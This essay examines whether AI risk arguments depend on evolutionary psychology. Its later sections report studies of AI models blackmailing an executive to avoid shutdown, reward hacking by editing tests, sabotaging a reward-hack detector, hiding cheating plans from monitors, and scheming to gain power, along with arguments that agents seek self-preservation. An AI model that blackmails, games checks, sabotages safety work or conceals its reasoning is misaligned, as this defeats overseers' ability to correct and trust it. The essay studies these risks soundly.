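Byrnes replied that none of this is surprising if people inherit different drives. A girl whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt them until she comes across them, which may take decades. As people get older, they have more chances to find the friends, jobs and opinions that suit them, so their genes come to matter more. Byrnes agrees that the cortex's large-scale wiring is innate, but an artificial network can also have an elaborate design and still begin with random connections.

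Heritability is also the wrong statistic for finding out what is hard-coded. Genes give nearly everyone two feet, yet the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because people usually lose a foot through accident or illness. If everybody inherited the same fear of heights, its heritability would be zero too. Conversely, Robert Plomin and colleagues found in 1990 that genes influence how much television young children watch, and no gene can have evolved for that. Pope himself guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values, and saw no conflict with shard theory.

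Miller's evidence refutes the view that children simply absorb their values from their parents. But it doesn't distinguish between inheriting a political attitude and inheriting a nervous temperament that makes some politicians more reassuring than others.

He also argued, against Turner, that genes never need to locate anything in an adult brain, any more than they need to inspect a finished spine to build one. Genetic variants produce slightly different brains, and individuals whose brains work better leave more descendants. This is true of evolution, but Turner was asking what the successful genes do inside a growing child. A blink reflex can develop from a fixed recipe before birth, but fear of something the child won't hear about for years needs a different sort of recipe, and Turner's argument limits what that recipe could contain.

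Miller's best point is that the genome can rely on the environment. Cosmides and Tooby have long argued that genes leave out whatever a normal environment will supply. A child will always meet solid objects, gravity and other people, so natural selection can favour genes that build a working adult mind only when these are present. Similarly, lungs need air to develop properly, but nobody says they learn their structure from it.

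### Where a fear of death would come from

On the Santa Barbara view, people inherit mechanisms for dealing with particular dangers, such as snakes, heights and violent strangers, along with the cues that trigger them. A general fear of death might be just these fears combined with the knowledge of what they have in common. The content of human values would then come largely from ancestral problems, and people everywhere would share most of these values because they share the mechanisms.

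Cannell thinks nobody inherits a fear of death, and says he had to learn his own. A dead person can't do or enjoy anything, so anyone who understands death and wants anything will consider it very bad. If most values arise this way, their details come from what people learn about the world, and genes contribute general drives such as curiosity, hunger and avoiding pain.

Shard theory makes personal history more important. A child who has had frightening experiences near deep water, or has seen how a death affected the family, will develop different shards from one who hasn't. Shared values would come from similar rewards and similar childhoods, and two people with the same genes could care about noticeably different things.

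Byrnes doesn't believe in a hardwired fear of death either, but he expects a much longer list of innate drives than Cannell does, including several that make people care what happens to others. He guesses that describing these drives would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Genes may help explain why a person finds rivers beautiful, but nobody has a gene for loving a particular river, which may come from an experience such as a first kiss on its bank.

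## Does the fragility of value depend on evolved modules?

Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, which he developed in several texts between 2007 and 2011, needs much less evolutionary psychology than Cannell supposed. Cannell named it among the ideas that rested on the Santa Barbara programme. It can seem to need an evolutionary account of the mind because Yudkowsky traced human values to natural selection.

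### A thousand desires

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why selection, which favours only reproduction, produced a species that invents condoms. In principle, selection could have produced people whose only desire was to spread their genes. They would eat because they knew food helps people have children, and would give up sweets once sweets became bad for them.

Brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any animal could reason about the distant future. An animal that likes apples doesn't need to know that stored fat will help it survive the winter and mate in spring. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already liked. Rebuilding the brain around a single goal would have been a far bigger change. People therefore have what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", for food, status, music, their children and much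 else.

This account involves hardly any modules. Genes supply a reward for eating fat, and the animal learns which prey is tastiest. Cannell and Byrnes could accept that much. Yudkowsky's list of innate rewards is longer than Cannell's, though, and includes helping siblings and arguing persuasively.

Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought that a superintelligent machine would need only one simple goal. *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) complains about how often they proposed one. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he claims that unless the future inherits human morals reliably and in detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of a paper called *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, concludes that a good outcome is possible but that no simple design will achieve it. Together, the texts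 argue as follows:

1. Selection left humans with many separate motives in place of one.
2. Human values therefore have no short description.
3. Anyone who writes a short description will leave something out.
4. If a powerful AI pursues that description, a single omission can ruin the outcome.

### Complicated or fragile?

Human values are complex if they have no short description, and fragile if a small error in the description can lose nearly everything of value. Complexity doesn't imply fragility. A library of a million books is complex, but most readers would never notice if one were missing. Simple things can also be fragile, since one wrong digit in a telephone number connects the caller to a stranger. Yudkowsky therefore needs a further premise to get from complexity to fragility.

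Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example of the fragility of value is boredom. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except our dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever.

Surely any intelligent being would get bored, since trying new things is useful? Yudkowsky answers that most possible agents would explore only as much as it paid them to. Suppose a diner who never gets bored will eat 10,000 dinners in a city with endless restaurants. Their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one visit reveals it. If she tries k restaurants and then always returns to the best, she can expect a total enjoyment of

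k/2 + (10,000 − k) × k/(k + 1)

This is highest when k is about 140, so she should eat more than 98% of her dinners at the same place. If new restaurants kept opening, she would explore more, but still only to find a better dinner. People also want novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky doesn't think every omission would be fatal. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities that matter most, and suggests we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these three. The AI researcher Katja Grace has objected that deleting a whole value is an unusual way to be slightly wrong. Programs trained on photographs to draw people make small mistakes, but they don't draw faces without noses.

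That is a good objection when the program is drawing typical faces, but not when it is searching for the picture that scores highest. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a leading image classifier would label with great confidence. They found many that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that the classifier labeled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence.

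The missing premise is therefore strong optimisation, meaning that the AI searches hard for whatever scores best by its own standard. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which allow four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains crash, at 0. The agent in charge agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.

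In one of their models of optimisation, an agent chooses each setting with a probability proportional to

e^(kg)

where g is the value the agent gives to that setting and k is its optimising power. Starting from four equally likely settings, the formula gives these results:

| Optimising power (k) | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
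| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

An agent with this mistaken value does little harm if it is weak but nearly always crashes the trains if it is powerful. Cross and colleagues prove that if the world has finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a mistake about a single state can be enough to cause a catastrophe. A junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, so to guarantee against catastrophe, designers would have to check how the agent values every one.

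The theorem shows that a disastrous set of values could pass the designers' test, not that training is likely to produce one. If the railway agent had overrated a setting picked at random, it would have favoured the crash only one time in four. Disaster is much more likely if most arrangements of the world are worthless to us, as Yudkowsky believes.

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell described conditions under which leaving out one attribute that people care about leads to catastrophe. Neth objected in 2026 that a simplified goal might instead take some account of every attribute. Cross and colleagues found conditions under which some goals of that kind are catastrophic too.

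Language models give some evidence that the problem isn't confined to theorems. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues trained models to predict the scores of a larger model, which stood in for a human judge, and then picked the answers that the predictors liked best. When they chose the best of several answers, the larger model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the original answers, and α and β are constants. Quality rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls. Larger predictors held up better, so a more accurate description of what people want makes optimisation safer without making it safe.

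Designers can also limit the optimisation. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction q of its possible actions, for instance the top 1%. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random action, so it lacks the unlimited downside that makes fragility alarming. However, it gives up some of the benefits of the very best actions.

None of this evidence concerns how human values arose. The fragility of value depends on how hard an AI optimises and where its mistakes are.

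### Complexity without modules

The evolutionary premise could still matter for complexity. To apply the dependence test, suppose that people inherit no modules at all, only a few simple drives and a general ability to learn, and that they get the rest from a rich culture. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest computer program that produces x, a measure known as Kolmogorov complexity. Then

K(values) ≤ K(drives) + K(learning method) + K(experience) + c

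where c is a small constant. The drives and the learning method might be short, but a lifetime of language, friendships and accidents is not. This substitute therefore leaves plenty of room for complex values. It leaves more room than the old premise did, because whatever people inherit has to fit into the genome's 775 megabytes.

The inequality sets only a maximum. AlphaZero learned from millions of games but had only one aim. So we have to find out whether human values are complex by looking at what people want.

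Arbital's *Complexity of value* does this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including life, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. It bases the intuition on the list having more than one item, and on many of the items having no obvious simple definition. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches the same conclusion with the example of a buyer who may care about price, safety, beauty, sustainability and the welfare of the seller. Even with only 24 criteria, the buyer would have to score and weigh them all, and the criteria can interact, with 276 possible pairs alone.

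Anyone can check these observations without an opinion about modules or the Pleistocene, so the claim that human values are complex easily passes the dependence test. A philosopher who thinks only pleasure matters will still reject the claim, and Arbital concedes that the question can't be settled without a theory of ethics. People also disagree about some of Yudkowsky's examples. He thinks a life of imaginary discoveries and friends would be nearly worthless, but when Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to suppose that their own lives had been a simulation, 46% of those told nothing more about their real lives chose to stay in it.

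As that disagreement suggests, dropping the Santa Barbara programme does affect the argument from fragility, because it raises the question of whose values an AI should have. A shared human nature had seemed to answer that question. If everyone inherits the same detailed preferences, it is reasonable to treat "human values" as a single set, which an AI could acquire from almost anybody. But if culture supplies most of the details, an AI that learned one society's values perfectly might be slightly wrong by another's.

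### Could a machine learn them too?

Cannell, Pope and Turner have all drawn some version of the hopeful conclusion that if values come from simple drives and a lot of data, a machine might acquire them in the same way. Turner and Pope point out that every general intelligence known to care about people learned to do so within its lifetime. A genome that can't specify the concept of a friend still reliably produces adults who value their friends, so engineers might find out how this happens and copy it.

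But a cat raised in a human family gets much of the same data as the children and doesn't come to share their values, partly because it learns less and partly because it has different drives. Without the social drives that Byrnes attributes to people, a machine could learn all about kindness without becoming kind. The more of human values we attribute to learning, the more depends on getting a small number of innate drives right.

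People can also know what others value without being moved by it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) notes that sociopaths are intelligent and morally aware, but their knowledge doesn't necessarily make them act morally.

Language models can show a similar gap. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave models control of an email account in a simulated company. In one scenario the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and a model may have treated the scenario as fiction, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the results show that a model's moral knowledge doesn't always control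 its behaviour.

### Do language models refute the early argument?

In 2023 many people thought GPT-4 had made the early writers on AI risk look wrong, because it could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and mostly behaved well. Matthew Barnett asks in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should therefore think alignment is easier than they believed.

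Barnett argues that specifying human values has proved much easier than MIRI expected, because designers now have a system that can identify good outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person. He insists that he isn't accusing MIRI of having thought that AI would never understand human values.

Defenders replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values, which meant finding a goal that stays good when something very powerful pursues it. They had never thought it would be hard for an AI to know how to get a woman in labour to hospital. The 2011 paper supports them on one point, because it recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values", which makes sense only if a machine can learn those values.

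An older exchange gives Barnett better support. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed building AI that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky predicted that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. According to Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. Yudkowsky objected that examples of smiling people fit more than one category, so nobody can be sure which one the machine has learned.

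Hibbard was right that a machine could learn to tell a happy person from a molecular smiley face, since any current chatbot can explain the difference. But a machine that answers such questions correctly might still prefer the wrong thing if it searched all possible outcomes for the one that scored highest, and ordinary moral questions don't test for that.

Barnett therefore has a good case against inferring that designers will leave out part of human values because those values are complex. A designer who can train a model on human writing doesn't have to sum them up in a short description, so the length of a full one matters less. His case against the claim that value is fragile is weaker. Some participants also pointed out that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI often meant what people would want if they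 knew much more and had reflected much longer. GPT-4 gives far less evidence about what MIRI meant.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* also addresses motivation. Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises, as we would expect of a person. This view was reasonable for a chatbot that mostly answered questions. The blackmail experiments make it less convincing for models that act on their own, although the experiments don't show what motivates those models.

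In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares focus their argument on motivation. They expect advanced AI to understand us very well, but argue that nobody knows how to train it to want what we want.

Heylighen agrees with Yudkowsky that values are too complex to program, but says that language models absorb them from text along with everything else. He thinks the models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users, so the remaining task is to make sure they apply the values they have learned. He adds that no computer could calculate a complete measure of value for the real world, which would rule out a perfect optimiser.

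The railway agent had no drive of its own either, and could do damage with whatever goal its designers gave it. It also didn't have to be a perfect optimiser. At a power of 10, it chose the setting it ranked highest only 70% of the time, yet that was enough to cut the average value to people roughly in half. Heylighen's case therefore depends on his claim that a model will take all the unstated human values into account when it interprets a goal. Current models often do, but it is unclear whether they will continue to when a task rewards them for ignoring one of those values.

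## Does human evolution show that trained systems acquire other goals?

The fragility of value would be much less alarming if engineers could reliably give an AI the goal they intended. The best-known argument that they can't is the evolution analogy. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who take contraceptive pills. Training might likewise favour one goal and produce a system that pursues a different one.

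### From taste buds to trained networks

The analogy grew out of Tooby and Cosmides's claim that organisms execute adaptations and don't pursue fitness. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their explanation that selection can't fit an individual's behaviour to a particular situation, and can only make some genes more common in later generations. In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides concluded that, luck aside, people behave adaptively now only because the present resembles the past.

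Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* compares a taste bud to a screwdriver. A Phillips screwdriver doesn't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed in the designer's mind and not in the metal. Taste buds had no designer. They evolved over a long history in which people who liked sugar had more children. That history produced a sensor connected to a reward, and it doesn't change when sugar becomes cheap and harmful.

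The essay doesn't mention AI. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for one that scores well on some objective. Training is an optimiser because it searches for a network that performs well. The network it finds might also be an optimiser, with its own objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser.

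Evolution was the main precedent for the AI risk arguments. It produced plants, which grow towards light without planning, and later people, who do plan. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a man who opens his fridge and eats a slice of cheese. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out how to satisfy it.

A trained system could acquire the wrong objective even if it is scored correctly. If every exit in a set of training mazes has a red door, a robot may learn to look for either exits or red things. Its score will be the same either way until it is put in a maze where the exit door is another color, such as blue.

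Nate Soares made a further claim in 2022, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expected an AI's abilities to start generalising to many new problems at once, without its good behaviour generalising too. He cited human evolution as a precedent, because people didn't start eating and mating for the sake of their genes when they became able to reason about heredity.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the human taste for sweetness as an analogy. Selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, so people came to like sweet things. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an observer of early humans could hardly have predicted this, and that it is just as hard to predict what an AI will want once it can make whatever it likes.

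### Matching the terms

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how its units affect one another. The usual training method, gradient descent, measures the network's error L on some examples and then changes every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × dL/dw

where η sets the size of the step. Selection can't calculate a direction. It depends on random mutations, and a useful one spreads only if its carriers happen to leave more offspring.

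People match the other terms in two different ways.

| In evolution | If selection corresponds to training | If a lifetime of learning corresponds to training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | AI researchers' search for better designs |
| Genome | Weights | Network design, starting weights and reward rules |
| Fitness | Training objective | What the researchers want from the finished system |
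| Learning within a lifetime | What a model works out while in use | Gradient descent |
| An adult's brain | The model in use | The trained weights |

The first version is more common, but a model's weights are a poor match for a genome. The weights hold the facts, languages and habits the model has learned, whereas a genome holds instructions for growing something that learns.

The second version appears in a LessWrong discussion, *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution*. It distinguishes two ways in which people's goals differ from what shaped them: people don't simply want as much reward as their brains can deliver, and they don't aim to spread their genes. An AI's goals could likewise differ from its training reward and from its makers' intentions. One objection in the discussion is that the gap between an AI's goals and its makers' will probably be much smaller, because developers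 choose the data and rewards with their own goals in mind.

### Landmines for hubcaps

The most thorough attack on the analogy is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, argues that evolution set only the rules by which brains learn and never corrected what a particular brain had learned, whereas developers train the finished behaviour directly. On the podcast AXRP, he said that the genome specifies the brain's starting point and contains very little information about behaviour.

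Pope also denies that contraception shows a trained system going wrong in a new environment, because a modern woman's brain learned its goals in a world that already had contraception. He argues that ancestral and modern people are the results of two separate training runs on different data, so a difference between them is no evidence of how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

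*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes a similar reply about ice cream. It argues that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise a liking for it, whereas developers who see a model doing something they dislike can train it not to.

Pope argues that human abilities rose suddenly because culture began to preserve what individuals learned. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.26 billion updates for every one that natural selection makes. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. If culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge would still accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate, because they already use most of their computing power on one large training run.

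Pope imagines a carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from this except not to do the same. He thinks the example of evolution is just as irrelevant to AI, even as an illustration.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far, because the same standard would rule out most comparisons with past cases whose causes we understand. He adds that if EVO-Inc. had also built the world's best cars, its methods would be worth knowing about.

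Pope is right about the separate training runs, and this rules out the simplest reading of the contraception example, but a narrower comparison still holds. Selection favoured certain innate rewards because they led to reproduction, and people who learned from those rewards came to want other things. Developers who choose a reward because it usually accompanies what they want are in a similar position, except that they can watch the results and intervene. Whether they will notice unwanted goals in time is an empirical question that we can't settle by studying evolution.

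### Does selection aim at fitness?

Kaj Sotala objects that the analogy is wrong about what selection does. Suppose a breeder who wants pale moths has 100 moths, and 60% of their copies of a colour gene are the pale version. He breeds all the moths with two pale copies, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. In the next generation, the pale version makes up 67.5% of the copies. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies, each original pale copy has left 45 copies on average, and each dark one 32.5.

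Those figures are the two versions' fitness. But the breeder wanted pale moths, and fitness is only a way to calculate how strongly he favoured them. Kimbrough's *Concepts of fitness and selection* (1980) similarly treats fitness as a measure of the intensity of selection, and argues that biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Sotala concludes that selection never trained humans to pursue fitness. It favoured many traits at different times, including a desire for sex, a desire for children and an urge to protect them, and most people still have all three. He also denies that contraception was a sudden break, since people have always weighed children against other things. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy recorded 141 births in the 1980s, of which 54 ended in infanticide. If developers select consistently for one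 trait, such as concern for human welfare, Sotala expects it to persist at least as well as the love of children has.

Leo Gao replied that wild moths differ from the breeder's moths. When soot blackened English trees, birds began to eat more pale moths than dark ones, and when the air became cleaner, the pattern reversed. The favoured colour changed twice, but each time it was the one that helped moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better candidate for the target than any colour.

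In the discussion that followed, Sotala accepted the weak conclusion that a goal, once it exists, will keep operating whether or not it still serves the purpose selection favoured it for, but rejected the strong conclusion that an AI's goals will therefore end up almost unrecognisably far from the intended ones. This distinction is more useful than arguing about whether evolution "optimises". However, his optimism depends on developers being able to select for concern itself, and in practice they select for behaviour that looks like concern.

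### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. He points out that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. If intelligence usually led animals to abandon reproduction, he says, we should expect to find ruins left by clever species that had died out. He compares critics who cite condoms as evidence of failure to an engineer who finds fault with one component of a machine that works superbly.

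His critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. For example, a gene could give its carriers 1% more offspring than everyone else, but reduce everybody's offspring by 2% once the whole population has it. The gene would spread because carriers would always have more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone had it, the population would reproduce at 1.01 × 0.98, or about 99%, of its former rate. If the population had only been replacing itself before, it would now shrink.

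*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* separates the success of the species from the goals of individuals, which Cannell's argument treats as one question. Humanity as a whole has multiplied, but most individuals make no deliberate effort to spread their genes, although they could, for example by donating sperm.

Population is also a poor test because it can keep growing for decades after birth rates fall. It has more than doubled since the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, although women now have about half as many children on average. South Korea's fertility rate is about 0.75 children per woman. If that continued, each generation would be roughly a third of the size of the one before. Cannell expects selection to correct such declines by favouring people who want children, and over many generations it may. This isn't very reassuring for AI, because a correction that takes centuries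 would come too late if a trained system can act within days.

### Repairing the analogy

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. If people had been bred for friendliness and obedience, he thinks, they would probably be friendly and obedient throughout the present range of human behaviour. If the breeders were careful, people might stop being so only at abilities far beyond ours.

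The best-known breeding experiment supports him, because selecting for tameness produced tame animals. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the tamest in each generation. Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. Foxes in this class whimpered for attention and licked their keepers.

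But a member of MIRI's staff replied that selection shapes only what it tests. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so tigers evolved to be hard for deer to see even though they look bright orange to us. A model might likewise come out of training with a glaring quality that none of the training tests detect. Another participant objected that developers have far more control than breeders because they can specify billions of examples, and that networks tend to learn simple solutions rather than just any solution that fits.

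*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that breeders have to wait for useful variation, but gradient descent doesn't. It also says that complaining that people don't want to maximise fitness is like complaining that a language model doesn't want to maximise its reward. Few developers want that; they care whether the model does what they trained it to do.

Steven Byrnes tried to fix the argument in a different way, by imagining a designer called Ev who builds humans on the savannah and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a learning brain and sensible rewards, such as pleasure from sugar and pain from injury. Her humans eventually invent things she would never have wanted, including sweets without calories. Ev chooses the rewards on purpose, as developers do, so this version avoids the objection that evolution is mindless. The example is hypothetical,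 so it doesn't show how often a careful designer would fail.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI motives, notes another difference. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to turn into a motive, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about honesty and harm when developers start to train its behaviour. Breeding animals that understand what the breeder wants would be a fairer comparison.

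Such animals might be easier to train, but they could also behave well only so that the breeder would choose them. Ancestral humans could not have done this with natural selection. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gave a probability of about 25% that a model would do something similar, performing well in training partly to gain power later. His estimate was for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation and has gone through ordinary training.

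Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), takes the worry about alien motives seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He thinks a strange goal is disastrous in a system that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but that developers of moderately capable systems don't need to build anything like that.

### What the analogy takes from evolutionary psychology

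The dependence test shows that the contraception and sweetener examples require only the weak evolutionary claim that selection favoured whatever spread genes, and the observation that people want other things.

Even if Cannell is right that people inherit a few rewards and learn everything else, a child who learns to love sweets because sugar triggers a reward will still grow up to buy sucralose. The example then becomes more relevant to AI, because such a child resembles a trained network more closely than a collection of evolved modules does. The argument also depends little on the details of the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA), since it requires knowing only that our ancestors had no sucralose or pills, not how large their bands were.

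Critics of adaptationism can provide more examples for the analogy. If music is a by-product, some people devote their lives to something that selection never favoured.

The bolder arguments require an AI's goals to be very far from the intended ones, in Yudkowsky and Soares's case, or the failure to be sudden, in the case of Soares's left turn. Adding all five strong claims of the Santa Barbara programme as premises wouldn't establish either conclusion, because both are about what gradient descent does, which researchers can test directly.

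### Coins, keys and cheating

In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues published experiments with an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a game of running and jumping. The agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The system's abilities carry over to a new situation, but it pursues an unintended goal there.

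In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they were later plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use, much as people keep seeking sweetness after they have enough energy.

Pope's objection about separate training runs doesn't apply to these agents, because each was a single trained network whose weights stayed the same while its surroundings changed. But the coin experiment also supports his optimism, since moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. The researchers knew which change to make because they had designed the experiment to produce the failure. It is also generous to say that the agent had a goal, since it may only have learned to run to the right.

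Recent language models provide evidence from more realistic work. Developers often train them on tasks that a program can score, and a model may find a way to get the score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One difference was that the model could see how the research tasks would be scored. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating matched the user's intentions, it said no every time.

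Ziqian Zhong and colleagues made cheating easier to identify in their 2025 benchmark, ImpossibleBench. They changed the automatic tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, for instance by editing the tests or adding a special exception for the tested case. In one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed this way in 76% of tasks. Both studies used models that are no longer the strongest, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

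Reward hacking isn't quite what the evolution analogy predicts. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct, whereas these models were rewarded for cheating, which was partly the developers' mistake. To support the analogy, researchers would have to show that this kind of training also changes what a model does in other situations.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training that were vulnerable to those tricks. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

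Betley and colleagues found a similar spread of misbehavior after training models on one narrow task, writing insecure code. In *Nature* in 2026, they reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

Pope's answer would be to train the bad behaviour away. After Anthropic's researchers applied ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations but often remained misaligned in programming tasks. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a related problem earlier in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan.

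MacDiarmid and colleagues had much more success with another remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. So the same rewarded behaviour led to very different conduct depending on how the instructions described it. This supports the central idea of the evolution analogy, that rewarding a behaviour doesn't determine the motive behind it. It also gives developers a way to influence the motive that has no counterpart in natural selection.

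The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where the tricks would work. Most of the resulting misbehaviour was easy to detect.

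## Do orthogonality and instrumental convergence need evolutionary psychology?

The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence would correct an AI's bad goals, and instrumental convergence gives a reason to doubt that most goals are harmless to people. If either doubt were mistaken, an AI with a goal that nobody intended would be a small problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both theses in 2012, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published an early version of instrumental convergence in 2008. Bostrom and Omohundro both mention evolution, but neither argument rests on evolutionary psychology. Their critics rely on it more when they argue that ambition and the fear of death are products of natural selection that a machine would lack.

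### Any goal, in principle

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use that skill for any purpose, so a very intelligent AI's only goal could in principle be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

One objection to orthogonality is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly good and then want it. Bostrom answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His indifference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. So even if every fully rational agent would care about morality, an agent that is very good at planning might not care about it.

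Drug research offers a small real example. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a program that designed molecules and penalised the toxic ones. When they reversed the penalty to favour toxicity, the program worked as well as before, generating 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including a known nerve agent.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent. He also says it might be hard in practice to give an AI a particular goal. How likely developers are to build an AI with a strange goal depends on how they train it.

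Bostrom brings up evolution when he warns against anthropomorphism. After quoting Yudkowsky's passage about the alien on the magazine cover, he adds that a real alien would at least have evolved, so we might expect it to care about food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these. The comparison illustrates how strange an AI could be, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because planning could serve any goal even if aliens cared about none of those things.

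### A robot that only wants to play chess

Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence starts with an agent whose goal extends into the future. The agent can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. For similar reasons, it will tend to protect its goal from changes, improve its thinking and acquire resources. Even an AI whose only goal was to have 32 paperclips might keep using spare resources to check that it had 32, if checking had no downside.

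He qualifies this in several ways. Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. As an illustration, he notes that a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain. He draws nothing from the animal's evolutionary history.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading, because filing a tax return helps people with nearly all their other goals, but nobody feels a drive to do it.

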